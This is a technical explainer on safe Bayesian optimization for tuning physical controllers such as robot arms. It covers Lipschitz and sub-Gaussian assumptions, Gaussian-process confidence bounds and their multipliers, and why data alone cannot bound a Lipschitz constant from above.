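# Lipschitz and sub-Gaussian assumptions in safe learning, and the problem of estimating their constants

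## What a safe-learning guarantee promises and what it assumes

Safe learning means choosing experiments on an unknown system so that, with at least a stated probability, none of them breaks a safety constraint. Engineers use it to tune robots, drones and industrial drives on the real hardware, where a bad setting can wreck the machine. The same mathematics applies when a physician looks for a better treatment and must not hurt the patient. Many safe-learning methods come with a theorem that guarantees safety if the user correctly enters a few constants before the first experiment, but users seldom know any of these constants. One bounds how fast the system's behaviour can change from one setting to the next, another bounds how complicated that behaviour is, and a third describes how large the measurement errors tend to be.

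### The problem

Suppose an engineer is tuning a robot arm's controller by adjusting its gain x, which sets how hard the motor reacts to a position error. A higher gain makes the arm quicker, but too high a gain makes it overshoot and jolt its gearbox, possibly hard enough to break it. Let f(x) be the safety margin at gain x: the load the gearbox tolerates minus the peak load during a test run, in kilonewtons. The engineer does not know f. A test run at gain xₜ returns a noisy measurement yₜ = f(xₜ) + εₜ, where εₜ is the sensor's error. Every gain tried must satisfy f(x) ≥ h, where h is the safety threshold, here 0. The engineer does know that the factory setting is safe, though slow.

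*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) posed the problem in this form and introduced the SafeOpt algorithm. In that paper, f is also the quantity to maximise. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) separated performance from safety, because a robot controller can track its target well on average and still overshoot a limit. The paper tested its method on a four-rotor drone.

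The ban on failures covers the search as well as the final setting. Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, distinguish this from constrained optimization, where only the final setting has to satisfy the constraint, and from methods that accept crashed experiments or work within a fixed budget of failures. The right choice depends on how much damage a failure does. A method that tolerates a few crashes can explore more boldly and may end up with a better controller, which suits cases where a crash only spoils one run. If a crash destroys the robot, there is also no trial phase in which to adjust the safety method. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, stress that an engineer cannot find the right constants by watching which values lead to accidents, and that any experiment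 to measure a constant must already be safe.

The guarantee is then that, with probability at least 1 − δ, f(xₜ) ≥ h in every round t. The failure probability δ covers the whole run. A method that kept each trial safe with probability 99% would give a much weaker guarantee, because over 100 independent trials the chance of at least one failure would be about 63%. The function f is fixed and only the measurement noise is random, so the guarantee has to hold for the particular machine being tested, not just on average over similar machines.

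The constraint also applies to f(x), the value without noise. That is right for the arm as described, because the error is in the sensor. If the peak load itself varies from run to run, f(x) ≥ 0 only means that the average load is tolerable, and a single run can still break the gearbox. An engineer who uses a SafeOpt-type method on such a machine has to raise h to leave room for the variation. Stenger and colleagues instead constrain the noisy outcome of each experiment, which is stricter.

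### Why some assumption about f is unavoidable

Suppose the engineer has tried twenty gains, all safe, and measured them without error. For any untried gain x, one function fits all twenty measurements and equals −5 at x, and another fits them and equals +5 at x. No procedure that uses only the data can tell these functions apart, so none can certify x. The same holds for any finite number of trials. Sui and colleagues call the problem without assumptions "clearly a hopeless task", and Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, likewise note that no algorithm can solve it.

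Continuity alone does not help, because a continuous function can stay at 0.6 everywhere except in a dip narrow enough to fit between two neighbouring measurements. To exclude the dip, the engineer needs a numerical bound on how steeply f can fall.

The guarantee also assumes that a safe starting point is known. Before the first run there are no data, and a Lipschitz bound can show that a point is safe only if a nearby point is already known to be safe. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that engineers can often use a simulation or their knowledge of the system to find a setting that is safe but performs poorly, which makes this the easiest of the assumptions to meet.

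### The Lipschitz constant and the certified radius

The simplest limit on steepness is a Lipschitz constant: a number L such that, for all settings x and x′,

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′),

where d is the distance between the two settings. For a smooth function of one variable, L is any number at least as large as the steepest slope.

Suppose the engineer has established that f(x) is at least 0.6 at the factory setting. Call this number the lower bound ℓ. At a distance d from x, the margin can have fallen by at most L·d, so it is still at least ℓ − L·d. That stays at or above h as long as

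d ≤ (ℓ − h) / L.

With h = 0, ℓ = 0.6 and L = 2, the certified radius is 0.3. Every gain within 0.3 of the factory setting is safe, including those nobody has tried. The engineer can run the arm at the edge of this region, obtain a new lower bound there and extend the region. The safe set, meaning all the points certified so far, grows outward step by step. It cannot cross a stretch of unsafe gains, so an excellent setting on the far side cannot be reached.

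The guarantee depends on L. If the true constant is 4, the data justify a radius of only 0.15, and an engineer who uses L = 2 will have no grounds for treating gains at distances between 0.15 and 0.3 as safe. In the worst case, the margin at a distance of 0.3 is 0.6 − 4 × 0.3 = −0.6, and the gearbox breaks.

Setting L too high keeps the machine safe but slows the search. With L = 8, the radius shrinks to 0.075. In one dimension, the region is a quarter as wide as with L = 2. With two gains to tune, its area is a sixteenth as large, and with ten gains, its volume is about a millionth. If L is far too high, the search can get stuck at the factory setting.

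### Sub-Gaussian noise and what it buys

Suppose the engineer derived the lower bound of 0.6 from ten runs of the arm at the factory setting, where the measurements averaged 0.70. How far that average can lie from the true f(x) depends on how often the sensor makes large errors.

The usual assumption is that the noise ε is sub-Gaussian with parameter R. This means that its mean is zero and that, for every real number ν,

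E[exp(νε)] ≤ exp(R²ν²/2),

where E denotes the expected value. The left side is the moment-generating function of the noise. It gives exponentially growing weight to large errors, so it can stay below the right side only if large errors are very rare. The right side is the moment-generating function of a normal distribution with standard deviation R, and the tails of sub-Gaussian noise are no heavier than the tails of that distribution. Normal noise with standard deviation R meets the condition with equality. Noise that never leaves the interval from −b to b meets it with R = b, whatever its shape. In a learning run each gain depends on earlier measurements, and so the theorems require the inequality to hold in every round given everything that happened before.

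The exponential form is what makes the condition useful. For n independent measurements, the chance that the average error exceeds w is at most exp(nR²ν²/2 − nνw) for every positive ν. The choice ν = w/R² makes this expression smallest, at exp(−nw²/(2R²)). Doubling it, to cover errors in both directions, and setting the result equal to δ gives

w = R · √(2 ln(2/δ) / n).

*Information Lower Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation* (Degenne and Mathieu, 2024) states this half-width for the plain average of sub-Gaussian data. The failure probability appears only inside a logarithm under a square root, so lowering it widens the interval only slightly.

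An engineer who knows only the variance σ² of the noise has to use Chebyshev's inequality, which gives w = σ/√(nδ). This width depends on δ directly rather than through a logarithm. The table compares the two bounds for ten measurements with an average of 0.70 and a noise scale of 0.1, and gives the resulting certified radius for each when L = 2 and h = 0.

| Failure probability δ | Half-width, sub-Gaussian (R = 0.1) | Certified radius | Half-width, Chebyshev (σ = 0.1) | Certified radius |
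|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| 0.000001 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 31.6 | none |

With an allowed failure probability of one in a hundred, using Chebyshev's inequality reduces the radius the engineer can certify by about a third. At one in a million, the engineer can't certify any radius. Reducing the half-width to 0.10 at that level would take a million test runs, compared with 30 under the sub-Gaussian assumption.

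Chebyshev's inequality is essentially the best possible bound for the plain average when only the variance is known, as Lugosi and Mendelson (2019) explain in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*. For example, a hypothetical sensor might read perfectly except once in ten million measurements, when it is off by 316 kilonewtons in either direction. The standard deviation of its error is 0.1 kilonewtons. Among ten measurements, the chance of one such misreading is about one in a million, and the misreading shifts the average by 31.6 kilonewtons, the figure in the table.

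This sensor's errors are bounded and therefore sub-Gaussian, but only with an R above 50. An engineer who computed the standard deviation and set R = 0.1 would underestimate R by a factor of more than 500, and a few thousand test readings would probably not reveal the mistake. Assuming a specific value of R is therefore a stronger claim than assuming only that the noise is sub-Gaussian.

Some estimators are less affected by rare large errors than the average is. The median of means, for example, splits the measurements into groups, averages each group and takes the median of those averages. Lugosi and Mendelson prove a bound of the sub-Gaussian form for it that needs only a finite variance. However, their theorem uses 8 ln(1/δ) groups, which is 37 at δ = 0.01, so it can't be applied to ten measurements. This is a limitation in safe learning, where each measurement is a run on real hardware.

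### Gaussian processes, kernels and the RKHS norm

Ten runs at every gain would be a wasteful way to learn a curve, because measurements at one gain also give information about neighbouring gains. Most safe-learning methods use this information by fitting a Gaussian process (GP), a statistical model of an unknown function in which the values at any finite set of points have a joint normal distribution. The GP gives a predicted value and a standard deviation at every point.

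The kernel k(x, x′) tells the GP how strongly the values at two points are related. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel, k(x, x′) = exp(−d(x, x′)²/(2s²)). It equals 1 when the points coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a speed set by the length scale s. After t measurements y = (y₁, …, yₜ), the prediction μₜ(x) and the posterior standard deviation σₜ(x) follow from

μₜ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y

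σₜ(x)² = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ k(x).

Here K is the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of tried points, I is the identity matrix, and k(x) is the column of kernel values between x and the tried points. The nominal noise variance λ is the value the user enters into the formulas, which may differ from the true noise variance. The prediction is a weighted sum of the measurements, so one very large measurement error can shift it substantially, as it would an average.

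Suppose s = 1 and λ = 0.01, and the engineer takes a single measurement of 0.70 at the factory setting. The prediction there is 0.69, with a standard deviation of 0.10. At a distance of 0.3, the prediction is 0.66 and the standard deviation grows to 0.31. At a distance of 2, the prediction is 0.09, close to the model's default of zero, and the standard deviation is 0.99, about what it would be without the measurement.

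The confidence bound around the prediction is

μₜ(x) ± β σₜ(x),

where β is the confidence multiplier. (Sui and colleagues and Berkenkamp and colleagues write the multiplier as √β. Fiedler and colleagues write it as β, the convention followed here.) At the distance of 0.3, a multiplier of 2 puts the lower end of the bound at 0.05, just above the threshold. A multiplier of 3 puts it at −0.26. Nothing about the arm or the data has changed, yet the gain is certified in one case and not in the other.

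Choosing β requires a measure of how complicated f is, and the kernel provides one. Weighted sums of kernel bumps, f(x) = Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ), together with the limits of such sums, form the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). The size of f in this space is its RKHS norm ‖f‖, whose square for a finite sum is Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ). The RKHS norm bound B is an upper limit on ‖f‖. A single bump of height 1 has norm 1. A function needs a larger norm to change by the same amount over a shorter distance. Under the squared exponential kernel with s = 1, a change of 1 over a distance of 1 requires a norm of at least 1.1, and the same change over a distance of 0.3 requires at least 3.4.

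*Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues, 2025) connects the norm to the confidence bound. When the measurements have no noise, the posterior standard deviation at x is exactly the largest error the prediction can make there for any function of norm 1. For a function of norm at most B, the error is therefore at most B·σₜ(x), so β = B is a valid multiplier. Noise adds a term that grows with R. Theorists derived formulas for this term between 2010 and 2021.

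Under the squared exponential kernel above, a norm bound B also gives a Lipschitz constant, L = B/s. The reverse is not true, because a curve with a sharp corner can have a small Lipschitz constant and still lie outside this RKHS, so no value of B is correct. L is also easier to interpret because it limits a rate of change in physical units, while B depends on the kernel and has no everyday meaning.

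β is not simply 2 because the rule that two standard deviations cover about 95% applies at a single point when f is a random draw from the GP. The safety guarantee makes a different assumption, that f is fixed and has a bounded norm. Kanagawa and colleagues recall that a random draw from a GP lies outside the kernel's RKHS with probability one whenever that space has infinitely many dimensions. They add that such draws usually lie in a slightly larger space of rougher functions, so the two assumptions are closer than they sound, but a percentage computed under one does not carry over to the other. The fixed-function assumption requires a norm bound but no probability distribution over f. Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that an adversary could pick any f within the norm bound and the confidence bound would still hold.

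Some algorithms use L and the confidence bound together, applying the radius rule to the bound's lower end. Others drop L and certify a point directly when the lower end there is at least h. *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (2021), a survey of 18 algorithms, groups most of its material by this distinction and lists estimating an unknown Lipschitz constant as an open question. Algorithms that drop L still need a limit on steepness, which the kernel and B provide through β.

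### Why the bound must hold at all points and all times

The theorems need a bound that holds jointly. In symbols,

P[ |f(x) − μₜ(x)| ≤ β σₜ(x) for all x and all t ≥ 1 ] ≥ 1 − δ,

where β may change from round to round. A bound that held with probability 1 − δ separately at each gain would be much easier to obtain, and it would not do.

The algorithm tries only gains whose lower bounds clear the threshold, and this selection favours dangerous errors. Among a thousand unsafe gains, noise may push a few lower bounds above the threshold, and the algorithm then classifies those gains as safe. Each new measurement changes the bounds and gives an unsafe gain another chance to be misclassified. With the radius rule, one lower bound that is too high certifies a whole neighbourhood, from which the algorithm can go on to certify more.

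With 1,000 candidate gains and 50 rounds, 50,000 statements must all be right. If each had a normal error, 99% confidence in one of them would require a margin of about 2.6 standard deviations. For 99% confidence in all of them together, splitting the allowed 1% chance of error evenly would require about 5.2. This rough calculation is pessimistic because errors at neighbouring gains largely coincide, and it fails for a continuous range of gains, which gives infinitely many statements. The theoretical formulas for β use a measure of how much the data can reveal about f instead of the number of points.

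Once the joint bound holds, the rest of the safety proof is deterministic. The starting point is safe by assumption. If every point in the current safe set is safe and every lower bound is correct, then every point the radius rule adds is also safe, so by induction the set stays safe throughout the run. If B or R is too small, however, the joint bound can fail with probability greater than δ, and if L is too small, the radius rule can certify a gain that breaks the gearbox even when every confidence bound is correct.

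## Slope bounds in optimization and control, 1972 to 2004

Mathematicians were using known slope limits in global optimization decades before SafeOpt. The aim there is to find the highest point of a function that may have many peaks, with as few evaluations as possible. An evaluation might be a long computer simulation, so a bad trial wastes time but does no damage. Piyavskii (1972), in *A certain algorithm for seeking the absolute extremum of a function*, and Shubert, in a paper of the same year, described a method that requires the user to know a Lipschitz constant L.

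### Cones above and below the data

Suppose for now that measurements are exact. The Lipschitz limit behind the certified radius also caps how far f can rise. Drawn over the settings, the highest and lowest possible values form a pair of cones that meet at the measured value f(xᵢ), one opening upward and one downward. With several measurements, the tightest cone applies at each x:

maxᵢ [f(xᵢ) − L·d(x, xᵢ)] ≤ f(x) ≤ minᵢ [f(xᵢ) + L·d(x, xᵢ)].

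Bouttier, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2020), in *Regret analysis of the Piyavskii–Shubert algorithm for global Lipschitz optimization*, note that no better upper bound on f is possible from the data and L alone. The upper bound itself has Lipschitz constant L and passes through all the data, so f might equal it.

To find a maximum, the method measures f where the upper bound is highest, redraws the bound and repeats. Between neighbouring points a and b on a line, the upper bound peaks at

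x = (a + b)/2 + (f(b) − f(a))/(2L), with height (f(a) + f(b))/2 + L(b − a)/2.

The function f(x) = x + 0.1 sin(40x) on the interval from 0 to 1 is a straight line with a small, fast ripple. Its slope is 1 + 4 cos(40x), so the smallest valid Lipschitz constant L is 5. At the two ends f is 0 and 1.07, and with L = 5 the upper bound between them peaks at 3.04, near x = 0.61. Measuring f there gives 0.53 and lowers the bound to two peaks of height 1.79. After these three measurements the user is certain that the maximum lies between 1.07 and 1.79 (it is 1.085), and can stop once this gap is small enough.

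Piyavskii's algorithm is close to the best possible for functions of one variable. *On the Number of Iterations of Piyavskii's Global Optimization Algorithm* (1991) proves that if the best algorithm needs n measurements to bring the top of its upper bound within a chosen distance of the true maximum, Piyavskii's needs at most 2n + 1. Even a correct L helps much less when there are more variables. *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (Malherbe and Vayatis, 2017) gives a worst-case error that shrinks like n^(−1/d) for n evaluations in d dimensions, whatever the algorithm. With ten settings to tune, halving that error takes about a thousand times as many evaluations.

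### Adding a noise limit

Control engineers needed the same bounds for noisy data. Milanese and Novara (2004), in *Set Membership identification of nonlinear systems*, wanted to predict a machine's next output from its recent inputs and outputs without first choosing a formula for the relation. They assumed that its gradient never exceeds a known size, which plays the part of L, and that no measurement is off by more than a known amount e. They then considered every function that fits both assumptions and all the data. At each x the values of these functions fill the range

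maxᵢ [yᵢ − e − L·d(x, xᵢ)] ≤ f(x) ≤ minᵢ [yᵢ + e + L·d(x, xᵢ)],

and Milanese and Novara proved that no narrower bounds are valid. The midpoint of the range is the prediction with the smallest worst-case error.

If L and e are correct, the bounds hold with certainty at all points at once. But repeated measurements do not average out the noise as they do under the sub-Gaussian assumption, because only the highest and lowest readings matter. With e = 0.1, ten readings at one setting that range from 0.66 to 0.75 place f between 0.65 and 0.76, and an eleventh reading of 0.70 does not narrow that range. The convergence rates in *Lipschitz Interpolation* (Huang, Roberts and Calliess, 2023) therefore depend on how often the noise comes near its limits.

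Milanese and Novara also gave a test of the constants. If the upper bound at some measured point falls below yᵢ − e, no function satisfies the assumptions, and L or e must be too small. For a given e, L must be at least the largest value of (|yᵢ − yⱼ| − 2e)/d(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs of measurements. A value that passes may still be wrong, and Milanese and Novara acknowledge that later data can refute it.

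To choose L within the range that passed, they fitted a rough model and used its steepest slope as a guide. In one example, they fitted a neural network to 3,000 readings of a water heater's voltage and temperature, taken three seconds apart. The network's slope reached 2.5 in rescaled units, and they set L to 2.7. They said the exact choice was not critical because the prediction error hardly changed for nearby values. This supports using the midpoint of the bounds as a prediction, as they intended, but it does not show that the true function stays within the bounds. The fitted model was smooth and may well have understated the true function's steepest slope.

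### Strongin's estimate

Piyavskii's method has the same difficulty, since users of a black-box function rarely know its L. In 1973 Strongin proposed taking the largest slope seen so far and multiplying it by a safety factor. Lera and Sergeyev (2013), in *Acceleration of univariate global optimization algorithms working with Lipschitz functions*, set out a procedure of this type for one variable:

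1. Sort the points measured so far from left to right.
2. For each pair of neighbours, divide the difference in f by the distance between them, ignoring the sign.
3. Take the largest of these slopes, or a small positive number ξ if all of them are smaller, so that the estimate is never zero.
4. Multiply by a factor r greater than 1, use the result as L to choose the next point, and start again once it has been measured.

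Neighbours are enough because the slope between two distant points is an average of the slopes in between. The procedure assumes that f is nowhere more than r times as steep as the steepest line joining two neighbouring measurements. The rippled line shows how this can fail, even with evenly spaced data:

| x | f(x) | Slope from the previous point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | |
| 0.25 | 0.196 | 0.78 |
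| 0.5 | 0.591 | 1.58 |
| 0.75 | 0.651 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 1.075 | 1.69 |

The largest observed slope is 1.69, and a safety factor of 2 raises it to 3.4, but the true constant is 5. Each ripple is 0.157 wide, so more than a whole ripple fits between neighboring samples, and the measurements mostly follow the underlying line. A factor of 3 would have been enough, but the table gives no basis for choosing it. If the ripple were 0.1 sin(40πx) instead, all five samples would lie exactly on the line, and every observed slope would be 1, while the true constant would be about 13.6.

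### Wood and Zhang's estimate

Wood and Zhang replaced the arbitrary factor with a statistical extrapolation in 1996. Their method is still in use: *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) offers it as a way to obtain the constant that its own algorithm needs. The user draws n random pairs of points, computes the slope for each pair and keeps only the largest. Repeating this m times gives m largest slopes. The user then fits a reverse Weibull distribution to them, under which the chance that a largest slope is at most y is

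exp(−((a − y)/b)ᶜ) for y < a, and 1 from a upward.

The parameters b and c set the spread and the shape. The location parameter a is the upper limit of the distribution and serves as the estimate of L. It can be larger than every slope in the sample.

*Data-Driven Abstraction-Based Control Synthesis* (2022) justifies its choice of distribution with a theorem about maxima. If the distribution of the largest of n values, suitably rescaled, converges as n grows, the limit belongs to the Gumbel, Fréchet or reverse Weibull family. It chooses the reverse Weibull because the slopes of a Lipschitz function are bounded above, and only that family has an upper bound. But a bounded quantity can also have maxima of the Gumbel type if values close to its bound are rare enough, and the fitted upper bound then has no clear meaning. The theorem also describes the limit as n grows, whereas the user has only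 finite batches.

The method also needs a lot of data. A hundred batches of a hundred pairs make 10,000 slopes, which is practical when evaluations are easy to run. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) fits the same distribution to the largest gradients of a trained network around a given input. An engineer with a robot arm can run far fewer tests, and cannot choose settings at random when every trial has to be safe.

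### Why samples cannot bound L from above

*Lazily Adapted Constant Kinky Inference for Nonparametric Regression and Model-Reference Adaptive Control* (2017) points out that, without noise, the largest observed slope is a lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant L. This is because L limits the slope between every two points, and the samples include only some of those pairs.

They give no upper bound. Let L be the true constant of f, and suppose some rule turns the samples into a number M that is meant to be at least L. Pick two neighbouring samples, let c be the midpoint between them, and choose a width w smaller than half the gap. Now add a spike to f:

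g(x) = f(x) + S · max(0, w − |x − c|).

The spike is zero at every sample, so g produces the same data as f, and the rule returns the same M for both. But from c − w to c, g climbs by S·w more than f does, so its average slope there is at least S − L. If S is greater than M + L, g is steeper than M, and the rule fails for g. The argument holds for any finite number of samples and any safety factor.

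The spike's height is S·w, so it can be made arbitrarily low by shrinking w. Sampling at random does not help. Malherbe and Vayatis prove that for any algorithm, any number of evaluations, any error and any probability below 1, there is a Lipschitz function on which the algorithm misses the maximum by at least that error with at least that probability. Bouttier and colleagues use a spike to show that no algorithm without information on smoothness can both determine when to stop and guarantee a chosen accuracy.

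The extreme-value fit also fails on a narrow spike. If the spike is 0.001 wide on an interval of length 1, a random pair of points shows its full steepness only when both land inside it, on the same side of its peak. The chance that this happens at least once in 10,000 pairs is about 1 in 200. Statistics can supply a lower confidence bound on L, which *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) constructs. An upper bound has to come from knowledge of the system, such as a physical limit on how quickly the load can change with the gain.

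### What an underestimate costs

In optimization, a wrong estimate usually does little harm. An optimizer that stopped after the five samples of the rippled line would report a maximum of 1.075 instead of 1.085. If it continued with the estimate of 3.4, one more measurement would correct the estimate. It would sample x = 0.9375, where f is 0.918, and the slope from there to x = 1 is 2.51. Doubling that slope gives 5.02, just above the true constant.

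Hansen, Jaumard and Lu (1992), in *On using estimates of Lipschitz constants in global optimization*, constructed a class of functions of one variable for which estimating the Lipschitz constant L as a multiple of the largest observed slope misses the global optimum, however large the multiple. But convergence does not require a correct L everywhere. Lera and Sergeyev state that the search converges to the global optimum if, from some iteration on, the estimate is large enough for the interval containing that optimum, even if earlier estimates were too small. If this condition fails and f has finitely many local optima, the search points still converge to one whose value is at least as good as any measured.

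Some optimization methods gain speed at a higher risk of underestimating the Lipschitz constant. Lera and Sergeyev describe a variant that estimates the constant separately for each interval, so that one steep stretch does not slow the search in flat ones. *Deterministic approaches for solving practical black-box global optimization problems* (2015) reports that local estimates can speed up the search considerably, but that using them without justification can cause it to miss the global solution, leaving the user with a worse design than necessary.

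Now let the same f be a safety margin with threshold 0.4, and suppose the engineer has measured only the settings 0.5, 0.75 and 1, all known to be safe. The largest measured slope is still 1.69, and the doubled estimate is still 3.4. Around x = 0.5, where f is 0.591, the radius rule certifies every setting within 0.056. That includes 0.444, where the true margin is about 0.35, below the threshold. With L = 5 the radius would be 0.038, and every setting within it is safe. A measurement at 0.444 would reveal a slope of 4.2 and raise the estimate to 8.4, but taking that measurement would violate the constraint.

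## From noisy data to confidence bounds, 2010 to 2021

The cone bounds of Milanese and Novara hold with certainty, but repeating a measurement barely narrows them. A Gaussian process (GP) averages repeated and neighbouring measurements, so its predictions improve with more data. A safety guarantee also needs a multiplier β large enough for the bound μₜ(x) ± β·σₜ(x) to hold at every setting and in every round. The first formula for a fixed function f gave multipliers above 1,000 for a run of 20 measurements. Later proofs reduced them to between 10 and 20, almost entirely by treating the noise better.

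### Splitting the error in two

The GP's prediction is a weighted sum of the readings, Σ wᵢyᵢ, with weights w = (K + λI)⁻¹k(x). Each reading is the true value plus a sensor error, yᵢ = f(xᵢ) + εᵢ, so the prediction's error has two parts:

μₜ(x) − f(x) = [Σ wᵢ f(xᵢ) − f(x)] + Σ wᵢ εᵢ.

The bracketed term is the GP's smoothing error, which would remain even with noiseless measurements. The last sum is the error from noise. *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits* (Chowdhury and Gopalan, 2017) bounds the two separately.

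The smoothing error needs only the norm bound B. In the kernel's function space (its RKHS), the value f(x) equals the inner product of f with the kernel bump centred at x. The smoothing error is therefore the inner product of f with the difference between a weighted sum of bumps at the tried points and the bump at x. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it is at most ‖f‖ times the norm of that difference. Multiplying out the square of that norm gives

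‖k(x, ·) − Σ wᵢ k(xᵢ, ·)‖² = σₜ(x)² − λ Σ wᵢ².

The right side is at most σₜ(x)², so the smoothing error is at most B·σₜ(x). This step involves no probability.

For the noise error, Chowdhury and Gopalan use the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality again and obtain

|Σ wᵢ εᵢ| ≤ (σₜ(x)/√λ) · Nₜ, where Nₜ² = εᵀK(K + λI)⁻¹ε

and ε is the column of all sensor errors so far. The quantity Nₜ measures how much of the noise the GP fits as if it were signal. It does not depend on x, so one limit on Nₜ covers every setting at once, including those nobody has tried. If Nₜ stays below some limit with probability 1 − δ, then B plus that limit divided by √λ is a valid multiplier.

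Both inequalities are loose, in different places, because they describe both errors as multiples of the same standard deviation. The earlier example of a single measurement at the factory setting shows this, with length scale s = 1, λ = 0.01 and a function of norm 1. At a distance of 0.3 from the factory setting, the smoothing error can reach 0.29, close to its bound of 0.31. At the factory setting, it can reach only 0.01, while the bound is 0.10. The noise bound is exact at the factory setting, but at a distance of 0.3, a sensor error of 0.1 moves the prediction by 0.095, and the bound allows for 0.31.

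### Settings chosen in response to earlier readings

If the engineer had fixed all the settings in advance, the noise error at a given x would be a sum of independent errors with fixed weights, and the sub-Gaussian bound for an average would apply with small changes. But a learning algorithm picks each setting after seeing the earlier readings, which can bias an average even when each reading is unbiased.

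Suppose the true margin at some gain is 0.5, and the engineer repeats the test once if the first reading falls below 0.5. The engineer then averages a low first reading with the second, but keeps a high first reading unchanged. With normal noise of standard deviation R, the resulting estimate is too high by about 0.2R on average.

The sum of the errors has no such bias. Whatever rule the engineer follows, the next error has mean zero at the time of the decision, so the expected sum stays at zero. A process is a martingale if its expected next value, given everything so far, equals its current value, and a supermartingale if that expected value is at most the current one. The proofs first bound such processes, then use the bounds to derive a statement about predictions.

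### Where the sub-Gaussian condition enters

Choose any fixed function g and follow the quantity

Mₜ = exp( Σₛ [ g(xₛ)εₛ − R²g(xₛ)²/2 ] ),

where the sum runs over the rounds up to t and M₀ = 1. Round t multiplies M by exp(g(xₜ)εₜ − R²g(xₜ)²/2). The algorithm has picked xₜ before the sensor produces the error εₜ, so g(xₜ) is by then a known number ν. By the conditional sub-Gaussian assumption, the expected value of exp(νεₜ) is at most exp(R²ν²/2). The subtracted term cancels exactly this amount. The expected factor is therefore at most 1, and M is a supermartingale.

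The derivation uses the sub-Gaussian condition only here. The setting xₜ may depend on earlier readings in any way, because the condition applies to the error still to come. The condition does rule out any choice made after seeing the current error. For example, an engineer who deletes readings that look wrong changes the distribution of the remaining errors, and the argument no longer covers them.

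M behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one coin and can never place a favourable bet. By Ville's inequality, the probability that such a gambler ever reaches 1/δ coins is at most δ. With δ = 0.01, the chance of ever holding 100 coins is at most 1%. This bound covers all rounds at once, so the proof does not have to divide δ among them.

A single function g only detects noise that happens to follow the pattern of g, whereas Nₜ responds to every pattern the GP can fit. The remedy is to average M over many functions, drawn at random from a GP with kernel k/(λR²). An average of supermartingales is again a supermartingale, and this one has a closed form:

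M̄ₜ = det(I + K/λ)^(−1/2) · exp( Nₜ²/(2R²) ).

By Ville's inequality, M̄ stays below 1/δ in all rounds with probability at least 1 − δ. Solving for Nₜ gives

Nₜ² ≤ R² [ ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ) ],

and putting this limit into the noise error gives the multiplier

βₜ = B + (R/√λ) · √( ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ) ).

Probabilists call such a result a self-normalized inequality because the chosen points set the scale on which Nₜ measures the noise. The random functions appear only in the proof, and f is fixed.

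After a single measurement with λ = 0.01, the determinant is 101, and M̄ reaches 100 only if the sensor error exceeds 3.7R. For one planned measurement with normal noise, a limit of 2.6R would give 99% confidence. The first limit is wider because the bound must also hold in all later rounds.

### Information gain

The determinant depends on which settings the algorithm tried. Half its logarithm, ½ ln det(I + K/λ), is the information the readings carry about f under the GP model. The information gain γₜ is the largest value of this information over all choices of t settings. *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues, 2009) made γₜ central to the theory.

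With s = 1 and λ = 0.01, one measurement provides 2.31 units of information. A second measurement adds 0.34 at the same setting, 1.18 at a distance of 0.3, and another 2.31 far away. A kernel that correlates distant points therefore keeps γ small, because the GP can already predict most of what new readings would show.

Srinivas and colleagues also derived how fast γ grows. For linear functions of d variables it grows like d·ln t, and for the squared exponential kernel like (ln t)^(d+1). For the Matérn kernels, which allow rougher functions and have a smoothness parameter ν, they derived a rate of t^(d(d+1)/(2ν + d(d+1))), apart from a logarithmic factor. Vakili and others later reduced the exponent to d/(2ν + d). With ν = 2.5 and two variables, it fell from 0.55 to 0.29.

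These rates leave out constant factors, so an engineer cannot use them to calculate a number for a particular run. The exact maximum is also hard to compute. Srinivas and colleagues point out that a greedy search, which always adds the point with the largest posterior standard deviation, finds at least 63% of it, so dividing the greedy value by 0.63 gives a safe upper limit. Even so, in experiments with temperature and light sensors, Chowdhury and Gopalan set γ to 1. They chose this value by cross-validation, which tunes a parameter for performance and has no connection with δ.

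### The successive multipliers

Srinivas and colleagues studied how to maximise an unknown function from noisy evaluations, a version of the bandit problem. Their algorithm, GP-UCB, always evaluates the point with the highest upper confidence bound. They derived one multiplier for functions drawn at random from the GP and another for a fixed function with a bounded norm.

For a random draw on a finite set of |D| candidate points, the multiplier is √(2 ln(|D|t²π²/(6δ))). With 1,000 candidates and δ = 0.01, it is 6.0 in round 20. For a fixed f, and noise that never exceeds σ in size, it is

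βₜ = √( 2B² + 300 γₜ ln³(t/δ) ), with λ = σ².

The paper uses β for the square of the multiplier. With B = 10, γ = 10, δ = 0.01 and t = 20, the multiplier is 1,148. Setting the norm bound B to zero would lower it by less than 0.1.

The multiplier is large because of how the bound is proved. Srinivas and colleagues assume that the bound held in all earlier rounds, use it to limit how much the error can grow in the next one, and apply Freedman's inequality, a bound for martingales with limited steps and variance. They also divide δ among the rounds. The last step only requires the squared multiplier to be at least 144γ ln(t²/δ), which would allow a multiplier of 124 in this example. The simpler expression with the cubed logarithm makes the multiplier nine times as large. *Streaming kernel regression with provably adaptive mean, variance, and regularization* (2017), which extends self-normalized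 bounds to an RKHS, describes the 2009 bound for fixed functions as "quite loose".

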